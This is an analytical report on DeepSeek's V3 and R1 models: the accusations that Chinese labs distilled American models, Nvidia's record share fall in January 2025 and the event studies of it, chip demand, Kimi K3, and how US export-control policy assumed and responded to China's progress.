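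The accusations became broader in 2026. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect model outputs. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House made a similar accusation against China in April. These statements concern the labs' general conduct and do not establish how DeepSeek trained R1.

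On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop quotes the advisory as saying that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports that the agencies accused DeepSeek of running an organised campaign since late 2024 to generate training data for R1, and said this made DeepSeek's claim of using very little computing power false.

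China rejected the advisory the next day, Associated Press (2026) reported. Its Commerce Ministry had already responded to an earlier accusation about Kimi K3. In a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was common in both countries. Distillation in general is common in both countries, and labs routinely use it on their own models, but that is not a defense against the charge of evading another company's restrictions.

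The agencies' charge and DeepSeek's denial could both be partly true. DeepSeek denied copying reasoning examples, but R1's fine-tuning data also included about 200,000 non-reasoning examples. Copying o1's reasoning would have been difficult because OpenAI hid the full steps. A lab could still have used o1's final answers to check its own model's work, or used o1's summaries of its reasoning as a guide.

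R1 would still have been inexpensive if DeepSeek had distilled it from OpenAI's o1. The reasoning examples in R1's fine-tuning data come to about 4.1 billion tokens. Buying that much text from OpenAI at o1's list price would have cost about $240,000, and R1's total cost would still have been less than a tenth of V3's. The larger saving would have been in research, because DeepSeek would have benefited from work OpenAI had paid for.

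R1-Zero is harder to explain by distillation. DeepSeek says it trained the model without any fine-tuning examples, and R1-Zero's output mixed languages and was hard to read, which would be unexpected from a model trained to imitate o1. Yet it was almost as good as R1 at mathematics. Unless DeepSeek misdescribed how it trained R1-Zero, most of R1's mathematical ability came from V3 and reinforcement learning, even if R1's later training stages drew on American models.

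## What investors assumed and why shares fell on 27 January 2025

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost $589 billion in market value, according to a Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore. The Kathmandu Post's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (2025), a Reuters report, gives $593 billion. Both figures are more than double the previous one-day record for a single company, Nvidia's own $279 billion loss in September 2024. Chip, power and infrastructure companies exposed to AI together lost over $1 trillion, according to The Express Tribune's *DeepSeek turns tech, Wall Street upside down* (2025). By then, V3 and its cost figure had been public for 32 days and R1 for a week.

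### The investment case of 2024

Investors who bought AI shares in 2024 mostly assumed that each new generation of models would need far more chips than the last. They also assumed that only a few American companies could afford those chips, which would protect those companies from rivals.

Forecasts at the time supported the first belief. In April 2024 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein that current models had cost about $100 million to train, models then in training cost closer to $1 billion, and those of 2025 and 2026 would cost $5 to $10 billion. Microsoft said on 3 January 2025 that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its financial year to June. After shares fell, Fortune (2025) wrote that the conventional thinking was that training required "inordinate amounts of compute and energy".

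Angelo Calvello retells an anecdote in Institutional Investor that illustrates the second belief. At a private dinner in 2024, someone asked the head of a well-known AI company whether he had a moat, meaning a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out. He answered that nobody else had raised as many billions as he had. But a Google employee had written in a leaked memo in 2023 that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat.

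The spending also had sceptics. In June 2024 David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia took Nvidia's expected annual sales of about $150 billion, doubled them to include buildings and power, and doubled the result again to leave the chips' users a normal profit margin. He concluded that AI would have to earn $600 billion a year to justify the chips. Jim Covello, head of stock research at Goldman Sachs, argued the same month that AI was too expensive for the problems it solved. Both doubted that customers would pay enough. Neither predicted that someone would train a leading model with far fewer chips, which was the worry in January. Most investors ignored them, judging by the rise of about 805% in Nvidia's shares over 2023 and 2024, according to StatMuse.

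### Nvidia's share price from V3 to the fall

The table gives Nvidia's closing prices on the days that matter, from StatMuse. American markets were closed on 20 January.

| Date | Event | Close | Change in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 December | DeepSeek releases V3 with its cost figure | $139.93 | +0.2% from the opening |
| 27 December | First full day after V3 | $137.01 | −2.1% |
| 6 January | Highest close of the period | $149.43 | +3.4% |
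| 7 January | No DeepSeek release | $140.14 | −6.2% |
| 17 January | Last trading day before R1 | $137.71 | +3.1% |
| 21 January | First trading day after R1; Stargate announced | $140.83 | +2.3% |
| 22 January | First full day after Stargate | $147.07 | +4.4% |
| 23 January | | $147.22 | +0.1% |
| 24 January | R1 ties for first place in a Chatbot Arena ranking | $142.62 | −3.1% |
| 27 January | DeepSeek's app leads Apple's American store | $118.42 | −17.0% |
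| 28 January | | $128.99 | +8.9% |

Stargate is a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and others to spend $500 billion on data centres, and therefore good news for Nvidia.

Nvidia's shares did not fall sharply when V3 or R1 was released, which suggests that neither V3's cost figure nor R1's ability was enough to alarm investors. The shares fell 2.1% on 27 December, less than the average daily move of 2.5%, up or down, between V3's release and 23 January. By 6 January they were 7% above their price on the day of V3's release, and they rose on 21 January, the first trading day after R1's release. They fell sharply only after DeepSeek had become famous, which fits the explanation that they fell because attention to DeepSeek had spread.

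These prices rule out a large early reaction but not a small one. A 2% fall, nearly $70 billion for a company of Nvidia's size, would be hard to distinguish from the stock's other daily moves. On 7 January, for example, the shares fell 6.2% without any DeepSeek release.

Most of the fall on 27 January happened before trading began in New York. Nvidia opened at $124.80, down 12.5%, about three-quarters of its loss for the day. Investors had therefore changed their minds between Friday evening and Monday morning. The selling started in Asia and moved through Europe, where ASML, a maker of chipmaking machines, fell 7%, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff*.

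### Which shares fell

Companies that supply AI computing suffered the worst losses. The chipmakers Broadcom and Marvell fell 17.4% and 19.1%. Morningstar's *AI stock rout* reports that even American utilities, which investors had bought because data centres need electricity, fell 3.6%. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, lost only 2.1% and Alphabet, Google's parent, 4.2%, while Meta gained 1.9% and Apple 3.3%. This suggests that investors did not mainly fear Chinese competition, because the American companies that sell AI models would then have fallen most.

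This test is imperfect because OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares and the technology giants have many other businesses. But it suggests investors were mostly reacting to the claim that AI needed less computing than they had thought. Most of the evidence on training costs was a month old by then. R1 was also very cheap to use, but DeepSeek did not publish the model's training cost until September.

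The figures in circulation also overstated DeepSeek's saving. Fortune quoted a note from the bank Mizuho that put DeepSeek's costs at a hundredth of a recent OpenAI model's and a tenth of Llama 3's. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B looks 30 times as expensive to train as V3 if Stanford's estimate of $170 million is compared with V3's $5.6 million, but the ratio is 11 when both are calculated at the same rental price per GPU-hour.

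### Why the reaction took so long

Investors may have reacted late because they weren't paying attention, or because they needed news of both V3 and R1. V3 alone could be seen as a cheap copy of GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. Only R1, which matched o1 in mathematics, suggested that a cheaply trained model could also reach the frontier. But investors had news of both models by 21 January, and Nvidia's shares still rose that day and the next.

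The Stargate announcement may have hidden a reaction to R1, because Nvidia opened 2.7% higher the next morning, 22 January, and the buying would have made any selling over R1 harder to see. On 24 January Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would spend $60 to $65 billion in 2025. This should also have helped Nvidia, but Nvidia's shares fell 3.1%. Some investors may already have been worried about DeepSeek.

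Investors also had reason to wait until outsiders had tested R1. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Marco Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compares the reactions to R1 and to a later Chinese model. Taboga writes that markets reacted to R1 after data on the app's popularity and independent analyses had circulated. Waiting for this evidence could explain much of the week's delay after R1's release, but it poorly explains the month's delay after V3's, because anyone could have checked V3's cost figure against Meta's published GPU-hours, as Simon Willison did.

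Jeffrey Emanuel, a blogger in Brooklyn, wrote one of those analyses, a 12,000-word case for shorting Nvidia (betting that its shares will fall), which he published on 24 January. According to Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*, he saw 35 people reading it the next day. Then two well-known investors, Chamath Palihapitiya and Naval Ravikant, shared it with their 1.8 million and 2.6 million followers.

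Emanuel's argument went beyond DeepSeek. In a note on the essay, *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia*, Willison (2025) lists four Nvidia advantages that Emanuel thought competitors were attacking: reliable drivers, the CUDA software, fast links between chips, and profits that Nvidia could reinvest. In a passage quoted by The Felder Report, Emanuel wrote that DeepSeek had matched other models at about 1/45th of the computing cost, so the industry had been "massively over-provisioning compute resources". The DeepSeek reports he drew on were already public. His essay spread during the weekend when investors changed their minds, but nobody can show how many people sold because of it.

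Some investors may also have understood V3 in December without trading on it. A short position in Nvidia opened at the close on 26 December was down 7% by 6 January, and one opened on 17 January was down 7% three trading days later. Such a bet makes money only if other investors soon reach the same view, so the lack of an early fall does not prove that nobody had read the V3 report.

The cost figure had been public for 18 trading days without a visible effect before attention spread, so R1 may have been a necessary part of the shock. But the dates count strongly against the idea that prices fell simply because DeepSeek had revealed something new. The main change between 21 and 27 January was that more people knew what DeepSeek had revealed.

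### What event studies found

Economists have tried to measure the effect of DeepSeek's release with event studies, which compare a share's return around an event with the return it would normally have had. The usual method first looks at a period before the event and estimates how closely the share follows the market. The abnormal return of share i on day t is then

AR_it = R_it − (α_i + β_i × R_mt)

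where R_it is the share's return, R_mt is the market's return, β_i is how strongly the share moves with the market and α_i is its average return when the market is flat. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days gives the cumulative abnormal return. On 27 January the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.5%. If Nvidia normally moves twice as much as the index, its expected return was about −3% and its abnormal return about −14%. The true effect was somewhat larger, because Nvidia is a big part of the index and dragged it down.

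*Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) studied the shares of 3,474 American companies from 21 to 28 January. About a fifth of the companies had mentioned generative AI (software that writes text or makes images) in calls with investors in 2023 or 2024. Their shares did 1.2 percentage points better than those of the rest, after adjusting for industry, size and other traits. Zhao attributes this to cheaper AI, which helps the companies that use it, and to open weights, which let them keep confidential data on their own computers. The advantage was larger for smaller and younger companies and for those that spend heavily on research. AI developers and hardware companies, which Zhao examined separately, had an average abnormal return of −4.6%.

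Zhao values the users' gain at about $200 billion, roughly a third of what Nvidia alone lost. That figure is relative to companies that had not mentioned generative AI, so shareholders as a whole did not gain this amount. The six-day window also includes the Stargate announcement, the first days of Donald Trump's presidency and the earnings season. But Zhao found no such advantage in the six trading days before the window, and the advantage lasted for a month afterwards, which a short-lived fashion would not explain.

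Chinese shares did not react quickly either. Li (2025), in *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch*, examined 152 Chinese AI companies and estimated their normal returns from 120 earlier trading days. From five trading days before R1's release to five days after, a period that ended on 27 January, the average abnormal return was −0.1%. Over the ten trading days after the release, it was 5.9%. Chinese companies that supply computing gained 15.1%, whereas their American counterparts fell.

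Li's longer-run results are fragile. The 20-day return was 3.6% measured against an index of 300 large companies but −4.2% against a broader index of 1,000, although Li describes the two sets of results as consistent. The tests also count every company once for each day of the window, which overstates the certainty of the results. With one observation per company, the ten-day gain of 1.1% against the broader index is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

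The choice of date can also decide an event study's result. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses 29 release dates and lists R1 twice, on 20 January and again on 27 January as its "market recognition". A researcher who picks the second date because prices fell on it is certain to find a reaction. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, avoids this by using announcement dates for all 47 models, 23 of them with open weights. DeepSeek's effect on Nvidia is obvious on 27 January, but a general pattern is hard to detect. Shares in American AI companies may have done worse around open releases, though Björkegren calls those results too noisy for much confidence.

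### Whether cheaper models reduced demand for chips

Investors who sold Nvidia reasoned that if AI models needed less computing power, companies would buy fewer chips. Others argued that cheaper AI would increase use so much that total demand for chips would grow. This effect is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

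Which side is right depends on how strongly use responds to price. Suppose each task takes 1/k of the computing it used to and its price falls in proportion. If ε is the price elasticity, which measures that response, use grows by a factor of k^ε and the total demand for computing changes by a factor of

k^(ε − 1)

If efficiency rises fourfold, demand for chips halves at an elasticity of 0.5, stays the same at 1, and doubles at 1.5.

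Nvidia made a related point on the day of the fall, in a statement quoted in *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). It called R1 "a perfect example of Test Time Scaling", meaning that a model gives better answers if it computes for longer. A reasoning model writes thousands of extra tokens for each question, so it can need many chips to run even if it was cheap to train. Nvidia had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument was sound.

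Evidence from before January also counted against the investors who sold. Chip sales soared in 2023 and 2024 even though, if Amodei was right, the cost of a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. V3 was a reason to expect lower demand for chips only if it meant that efficiency would now grow faster than use.

Demand for Nvidia's products did not fall, and its revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to Taboga. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its latest quarter, twice as much as a year earlier, according to Xinhua, and about 93% of it came from data centres. By May 2026 a share cost $220.85, according to StatMuse, 55% more than before the January 2025 fall and 86% more than after it.

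Taboga calls this the "Jevons paradox in practice". The figures fit that description but do not prove it, because nobody knows how many chips companies would have bought without DeepSeek. Models also became much more capable, and people began using them as agents that work through long tasks, which would have raised demand at any given price. Chip sales also depend on what buyers expect to need, so during a spending boom companies could temporarily buy more chips than they use. But the prediction that cheaper models would shrink Nvidia's sales has been wrong for almost two years.

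The second belief, that money would protect American labs from rivals, has held up less well. Taboga estimates how many tokens developers processed each week through OpenRouter.

| Week beginning | All models | Closed models of four American labs | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

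The four labs are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Use of their closed models grew almost fortyfold, but most of the growth in 2026 went to others. OpenRouter attracts developers who switch models easily, and most corporate customers probably switch less. Still, investors in January 2025 sold shares in chipmakers, whose sales kept growing, and mostly kept their shares in the big AI companies, even though these had become more exposed to competition.

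### Reactions to V4 and Kimi K3

When DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, share prices hardly reacted. The following Monday, the stock markets of South Korea and Taiwan, where many of the world's chips are made, reached new highs, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said that investors now expected new competitors and that this was "baked into valuations". V4 was also less surprising because it ranked among the leading open models, not clearly ahead of them. Yet DeepSeek had adapted V4 to Huawei's chips, which threatened Nvidia more directly than anything about R1.

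Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, had a larger effect than R1. The table gives Taboga's figures for both episodes. The R1 figures cover only 27 January, because Taboga measures from the close on 24 January. The K3 figures cover 16 and 17 July.

| Share or index | After R1 | After Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 (large technology companies) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
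| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | Not listed | −35.1% |

Taboga attributes the difference to price. R1 cost about a twenty-seventh as much to use as o1. Moonshot, by contrast, charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, half of what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 also used many tokens, so running a standard set of tests on it cost only 29% less than on OpenAI's model. Investors therefore learned of another strong competitor but not of a cheaper way to build AI, and K3's release hurt Chinese labs that sold similar models and had no larger business to support them. Goldman Sachs analysts said investors worried about unstable prices and about how long any Chinese lab could stay ahead, according to The Standard's *Moonshots Kimi K3 debut seen as AIs next DeepSeek Moment*.

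K3's ability was a surprise too. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Amodei and many others had not expected a Chinese model so close to the best American ones for another six months. Yet Nvidia fell only 4.6%, much less than it should have if ability alone could cause a crash like that of January 2025. Part of even that fall had other causes, since chip shares were already dropping before K3 came out and fighting between the United States and Iran had intensified.

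The comparison is also limited because investors could not sell Zhipu or MiniMax shares in January 2025. Zhipu's shares began trading only in January 2026 (Quartz, 2026). If such companies had been listed a year earlier, their shares might also have fallen after R1.

Investors reacted to K3 within two days, after taking a week to react to R1 and a month to react to V3's cost figure. By July 2026 many of them were following Chinese labs closely, and independent testers published K3's scores almost at once, which made a faster reaction possible.

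## What US chip policy assumed and how officials responded

US officials had restricted chip sales to China for more than two years by the time R1 came out. They believed advanced AI required chips China could neither make nor replace, but they seldom said how far ahead the United States was and never gave a date by which the controls should have worked.

### What the controls were meant to do

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set out the reasoning in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), three weeks before the first general rule. He said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. He cited Russia as evidence that export controls could weaken an adversary, saying it had been reduced to putting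 dishwasher chips in military equipment. Kevin Wolf, who had run export controls at the Commerce Department under President Obama, called the speech "a transformational document" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*.

The first rule followed on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that China used advanced chips for weapons, military planning and surveillance. The announcement, made less than eight weeks before ChatGPT came out, mentioned China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030 but not language models.

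Outside analysts described a more ambitious goal than officials did. CSIS's *Seismic Shift* concluded that the measures were meant to "dramatically slow, if not freeze" China's development, and CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), from another Washington think tank, also used the word "freeze". Such a policy can work only if buyers have no alternative. According to *United States Announces Export Controls*, a legal note on the rule, China made no chips of equal quality. Critics thought the controls would change that. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* summarised their argument that Chinese chip designers had been unable to compete with Nvidia because they had too few customers, and that the United States was now giving them Nvidia's customers.

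A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) addressed large AI models directly, warning that China could use frontier models for automatic target recognition, missile guidance and cyberattacks. It also acknowledged that some chips the first rule allowed, including the H800, had turned out to be "nearly comparable" to the banned ones for training AI.

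The table lists the main official statements before V3. None of them included a deadline.

| Date | Speaker or body | What the policy should achieve | Stated American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Sullivan | The largest possible lead in basic technologies | None given |
| October 2022 | Bureau of Industry and Security | Keep advanced chips from China's military and security services | None given |
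| October 2023 | Bureau of Industry and Security | Limit the training of frontier models with military uses | None given |
| December 2023 | Gina Raimondo, Commerce Secretary | Stop China from catching up | "A couple of years" |
| April 2024 | Raimondo | Keep the best chips from China | "Years", for chips |
| October 2024 | President Biden | Protect American leadership in AI | A head start |
| November 2024 | US-China Commission | Win a race to AGI | Ahead in AI models, by an unstated amount |

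Biden's entry comes from his national security memorandum on AI of 24 October 2024, in which he also warned that competitors were working hard to catch up.

### How large officials thought the lead was

Raimondo gave the clearest number when she told a defence conference on 2 December 2023 that the United States was "a couple of years ahead of China" and would not let it catch up, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Game on’* (2023). Her estimate covered supercomputers, AI and AI chips together. It was about twice the real gap in models, which was roughly a year, but it may have understated the US lead in chips. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) estimated in August 2024 that Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips.

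Officials often moved between chips and models in this way because they assumed a lead in one would produce a lead in the other. In April 2024 Lesley Stahl of CBS asked Raimondo about a new Huawei phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip. Raimondo replied that the chip was years behind American ones, which she took as evidence that "the export controls are working", according to CBS News' *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on U.S. microchip production* (2024). But Bloomberg's *Raimondo Says Huawei’s Chip Breakthrough Is Years Behind US Tech* (2024) described the same chip as generations ahead of where the United States had hoped to stop China. Huawei's supplier had made it with a 7-nanometre process, and the 2022 rule was meant to keep Chinese factories from making logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres and below (smaller is more advanced).

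Raimondo's reasoning was weak because Chinese chips were already years behind before the controls. To show that the controls worked, she would have needed an estimate of how good Huawei's chip would have been without them.

Other officials worried that the lead was disappearing. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress* on 19 November 2024. The report's first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI before China did. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, which covered events up to 11 October, before DeepSeek released R1-Lite-Preview or V3.

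The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) described the United States and China as "neck-and-neck" in critical technologies as a whole, including batteries, where China was well ahead. In AI, it thought the United States led in chips, computing power and models, but it was alarmed by the speed of China's progress and noted that China had shown "some ability to innovate around" the export controls. A footnote in USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the full report, cites the technology analyst Dan Wang's view that outsiders underestimate Chinese innovation because much of it happens in less glamorous manufacturing.

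### Why the rules did not stop V3

Export controls stop new sales but don't remove chips already in a country. The chips DeepSeek already had included High-Flyer's A100s and the H800s it used for V3.

The Bureau knew that buyers might stockpile. It wrote in 2023 that delaying the first rule by six months would have given Chinese companies time to buy up chipmaking machines and supercomputer parts. But by allowing the H800, it gave AI labs more than six months to buy chips almost as useful for training as the banned H100. It had also seen reports of Chinese companies buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. The new rule covered those subsidiaries, and the Bureau asked cloud providers to comment on possible further rules for remote use.

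The 2023 rule was harder to get around, but Nvidia managed it again with the H20. Besides total processing performance, the Bureau now looked at performance density, which is that number divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that buyers could not simply combine many small chips. A data-centre chip fell under the lower tier of the rule if it had

- a total performance of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or
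- a total performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

The H20 has a total performance of 2,368 and an area of about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a performance density of 2.9. It fell just over 1% below the threshold in the first test and 9% below the threshold in the second.

In December 2023, Raimondo said that if a company redesigned a chip to fall just below a limit and it still let China do AI, she would control it "the very next day". Martin (2023) reported from the same event, in *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*, that Nvidia had already designed three new chips for China. One of them, the H20, stayed legal to sell there for another 16 months.

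Even a ban without loopholes would have taken time to have an effect. Suppose that American labs multiply their computing power by g every year, that a Chinese lab can buy no more chips, and that both sides become more efficient by a factor of a every year. After t years, the ban has added

extra lag = t × ln g ÷ (ln g + ln a)

to whatever gap existed before. If g and a are both four, the extra lag is half of t. A complete freeze in October 2023 would thus have put Chinese labs seven months further behind by the time of V3, and 18 months further behind after three years.

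The gap shrank instead, from 14 months for GPT-4 to less than ten for V3, and has mostly stayed below ten months since. So at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. Either Chinese labs kept getting more computing power, or they improved their efficiency faster than American labs.

### Whether DeepSeek showed that the controls failed

People who consider the controls futile emphasise efficiency. ITIF's *China May Soon Be the Top AI Innovator in the World* (2024) made this case before V3 existed, calling the controls counterproductive because they had spurred China to build up its own suppliers while companies got around the limits by training in public clouds. V3 then seemed to confirm this. DeepSeek's engineers had worked around the H800's slow links and published their methods, so other Chinese labs could use them. *Two Loops*, a later working paper for the USCC, credits Chinese labs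 with advances in model design and training that are now industry standards. If scarcity produced these advances, the United States helped to create a more efficient competitor.

This account probably overstates the role of scarcity. High-Flyer built its low-cost A100 cluster in 2021, before any of these controls, so its engineers were already thrifty. Mixtures of experts and 8-bit arithmetic cut costs for any lab, and American labs used them too. The work on slow links is the best evidence that the controls prompted new methods, but it mostly made up for a handicap the controls created.

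Defenders of the controls reply that DeepSeek succeeded because of loopholes and would have done better with more chips. Liang Wenfeng had said his company's problem was chip bans rather than money, and his engineers later wrote that regulation had limited the size of V3's cluster. Gregory Allen of CSIS argued in Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development* that without the controls, the largest AI supercomputers would very likely already be in China.

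*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer and Sheehan (2025), also supports the idea that the controls had a delayed effect. They judge that the controls did little at first because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. By mid-2025 they saw signs of a shortage, including reports that DeepSeek's next reasoning model might be late for lack of good chips. DeepSeek did not release V4 until April 2026, which is consistent with a shortage, though other problems could have delayed it.

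This defence is hard to disprove if its supporters count every Chinese success as a loophole and every Chinese failure as a result of the controls. Raimondo came close to doing so with Huawei's chip. The two accounts do make different predictions, however:

- **Computing power.** If the controls are futile, Chinese labs should stay close to the frontier even as their share of the world's computing power falls. If the controls only act slowly, labs should stay close only while they can buy, rent or smuggle chips.
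- **Where labs struggle.** A lab short of chips can still train one excellent model by concentrating on it. It should have more trouble running many experiments or serving many users.
- **Chinese hardware.** A frontier model trained entirely on Chinese chips would be strong evidence that the controls no longer limited what the best labs could build.

The evidence so far is mixed. DeepSeek's efficiency seems to have risen faster than the usual trend between V2 and V3, which favours the first account. But SemiAnalysis's estimate of its chip stock suggests that DeepSeek's computing power was not fixed. US officials have changed the rules so often that no ban on a useful chip has lasted long enough for a clear test.

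Whether the controls failed also depends on their goal. They did not keep China from coming close to the American frontier, as Raimondo had promised they would. They may still have achieved Sullivan's aim of a larger lead than the United States would otherwise have had. Liang's complaint and the limit on V3's cluster are good evidence that the controls slowed DeepSeek down, but nobody has shown by how much.

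### How Washington responded

On 27 January 2025, the day Nvidia's shares fell, President Trump called DeepSeek's release "a wake-up call for our industries". He also said cheaper AI could be good for the United States. He did not estimate the gap between American and Chinese AI, but he called for American companies to compete harder.

Some officials revised their estimates. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said in the summer of 2025 that since DeepSeek's launch the United States was "only maybe three to six months ahead" in models, according to Fox Business. He put Nvidia about two years ahead of Huawei in chips and said the American lead in chip manufacturing was larger still. His estimate was more precise than most earlier official statements because he gave separate figures for models and chips. But he may have overcorrected, since Epoch AI later put the average gap at seven months.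 He also warned against "excessive regulation" in the same report, and a narrow lead helped his argument.

The Pentagon also changed its description of Chinese AI. In its December 2025 report to Congress, it wrote that China's progress on language and reasoning models in 2024 had "narrowed the performance gap" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2025); that progress came before Nvidia's shares fell.

Other officials still believed in a large lead, or gave no new estimate, and argued about what to do. Raimondo's position had begun to shift before R1. Near the end of her term she told The Wall Street Journal that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand" and that American investment in chip factories mattered more than export controls, according to 3DTested's *Holding back China's chipmaking progress is a fool’s errand*. She left office on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, so the later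 market shock can't have prompted her remarks. Her successor, Howard Lutnick, still considered DeepSeek far behind in September 2025, months after Sacks had called the lead narrow.

The House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party published *DeepSeek Unmasked* in April 2025. The report accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China, copying American models and using restricted Nvidia chips, and recommended broader export controls with better enforcement. Members who thought DeepSeek had depended on American chips and models saw its success as a reason to tighten the policy.

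The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and began to license them again in August. Sacks justified selling by saying that the United States would win if 80% of the world used American technology in five years, and lose if Huawei had that share. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company would profit, made the same argument. Sullivan's goal had been to keep the largest possible lead, which meant withholding chips, whereas keeping customers from Huawei required selling them.

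The Commission's staff questioned whether controlling chips was enough. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models reduce the computing needed to put AI to use, so China can deploy them throughout its factories and collect industrial data that American labs lack. On this view, China might gain an advantage even if chip controls succeeded in limiting training.

Kimi K3 gave Washington another surprise in July 2026. Chow (2026) reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the US lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks" after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba. K3 did trail by only weeks on the Artificial Analysis index, but its estimated lag on Epoch AI's index was still several months.

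Chow listed three questions officials now faced: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States, and how to spread American AI abroad. None was about chip sales to China, although restrictions on those sales remained in force. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Chow that he didn't think "anybody truly knows what's going on".

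### Surprise in Beijing

China's leaders also seem to have underestimated their own labs. Singer and Sheehan write that by 2022 many in the Communist Party believed China had caught up with the United States in important areas of AI, such as facial recognition. That confidence ended with the release of ChatGPT, which came only weeks after the first American chip rule, before anyone in Beijing knew how mild the rule's early effects would be. Regulators softened a strict draft law on generative AI between April and July 2023, and the government put off a general AI law to help companies catch up.

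Singer and Sheehan write that China's leadership was "seemingly surprised by their developers' success" after R1. It invited AI pioneers to high-level meetings and pressed local governments to adopt AI faster. Provincial authorities reportedly began screening DeepSeek's potential investors, and some employees had to hand in their passports.

"Seemingly" is apt because Singer and Sheehan infer the Chinese leadership's surprise from changes in policy and cite no leader's private estimate. Some officials had also noticed DeepSeek before the market did, as Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on 20 January 2025, a week before Nvidia's shares fell. But if the leadership as a whole was surprised, distance, language and prejudice against China cannot fully explain the surprise in Washington.
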